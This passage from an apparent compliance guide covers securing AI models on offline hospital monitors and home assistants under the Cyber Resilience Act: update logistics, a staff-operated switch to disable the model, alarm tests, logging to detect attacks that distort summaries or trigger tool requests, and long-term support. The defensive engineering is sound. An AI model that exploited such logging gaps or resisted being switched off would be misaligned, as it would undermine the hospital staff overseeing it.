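Some hospitals keep their monitors off the network. If 600 of the maker's 2,000 monitors are offline and a technician can update 20 a day, one technician would need 30 working days to update them all. During that time, anyone could use the published attack against monitors not yet updated. Hospital staff could install a signed update from a USB stick sooner, if the maker has designed and tested that method.

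EN 304 223 requires a contingency plan for cases where the maker can't provide an update. On the monitor, the best plan is a switch that lets hospital staff turn off the model while the readings and alarms keep working. The evaluator disconnects the monitor from the network, turns the model off, restarts the monitor and restores an old settings file. The test passes if the model stays off each time and every alarm still sounds within five seconds.

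The maker could also have the model switch off if the monitor receives no signed status file for 90 days. This limits how long a forgotten monitor stays exposed, but a hospital that misses a file delivery would lose its summaries needlessly. Showing on-screen warnings for the two weeks before the shutoff would make that less likely.

Detecting attacks on an offline device depends on local logs. A complete record of the model's input would help investigators most, but it would also create a second copy of the patient's notes. A more private log would record the time, the build, the source of each text, any tool request and the application's response. It would also include a hash of each note, so investigators could check whether the note in the hospital's record is still the one the model read. At 300 bytes per answer and 100 answers a day, a year of entries would take about 11 MB.

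Such a log will miss an attack that only distorts a summary, because the application has nothing to reject. The monitor could have a button that reports a wrong summary and saves the full input in encrypted form for 30 days. The home assistant's maker can't count on having any log. The Cyber Resilience Act requires products to record security-related activity but lets users opt out, according to the text of the act on cyberresilienceact.eu.

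Sorena AI's *FAQ item index* notes that the act doesn't prescribe how a maker must learn of an attack. A maker that never collects logs or reads complaints may therefore never become aware of one, and its reporting deadlines would never start, which gives makers an incentive not to look. An assessor should ask who reads the logs, how often, and how a hospital or customer can send them to the maker.

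### When support outlasts the base model

The Cyber Resilience Act sets a minimum support period of five years, unless people will use the product for less time. SCHUTZWERK points out that products with a longer expected life need longer support. If the maker sells its last home assistant in June 2030, it has to handle vulnerabilities until at least June 2035. The publisher of a base model released in 2026 may have stopped maintaining it long before then.

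Under the Commission's draft, makers don't have to report flaws to a maintainer that no longer exists, but they still have to handle those flaws themselves. A maker should therefore keep the original 16-bit model, the compression settings, the build tools and the attack sets, because without them it couldn't produce or test a corrected build in 2034.

Replacing the base model may not be possible on old hardware. A maker can stop fixing an earlier software version if users can move to the latest one at no extra cost, but according to SCHUTZWERK, new hardware counts as an extra cost. If the replacement model needs more memory than the 2030 assistant has, the maker has to keep supporting the old version. It could tighten the checks in the application or, as a last resort, remove tools it can no longer protect. After the support period, the maker can stop fixing vulnerabilities, but it still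 has to report any active exploitation it learns about.
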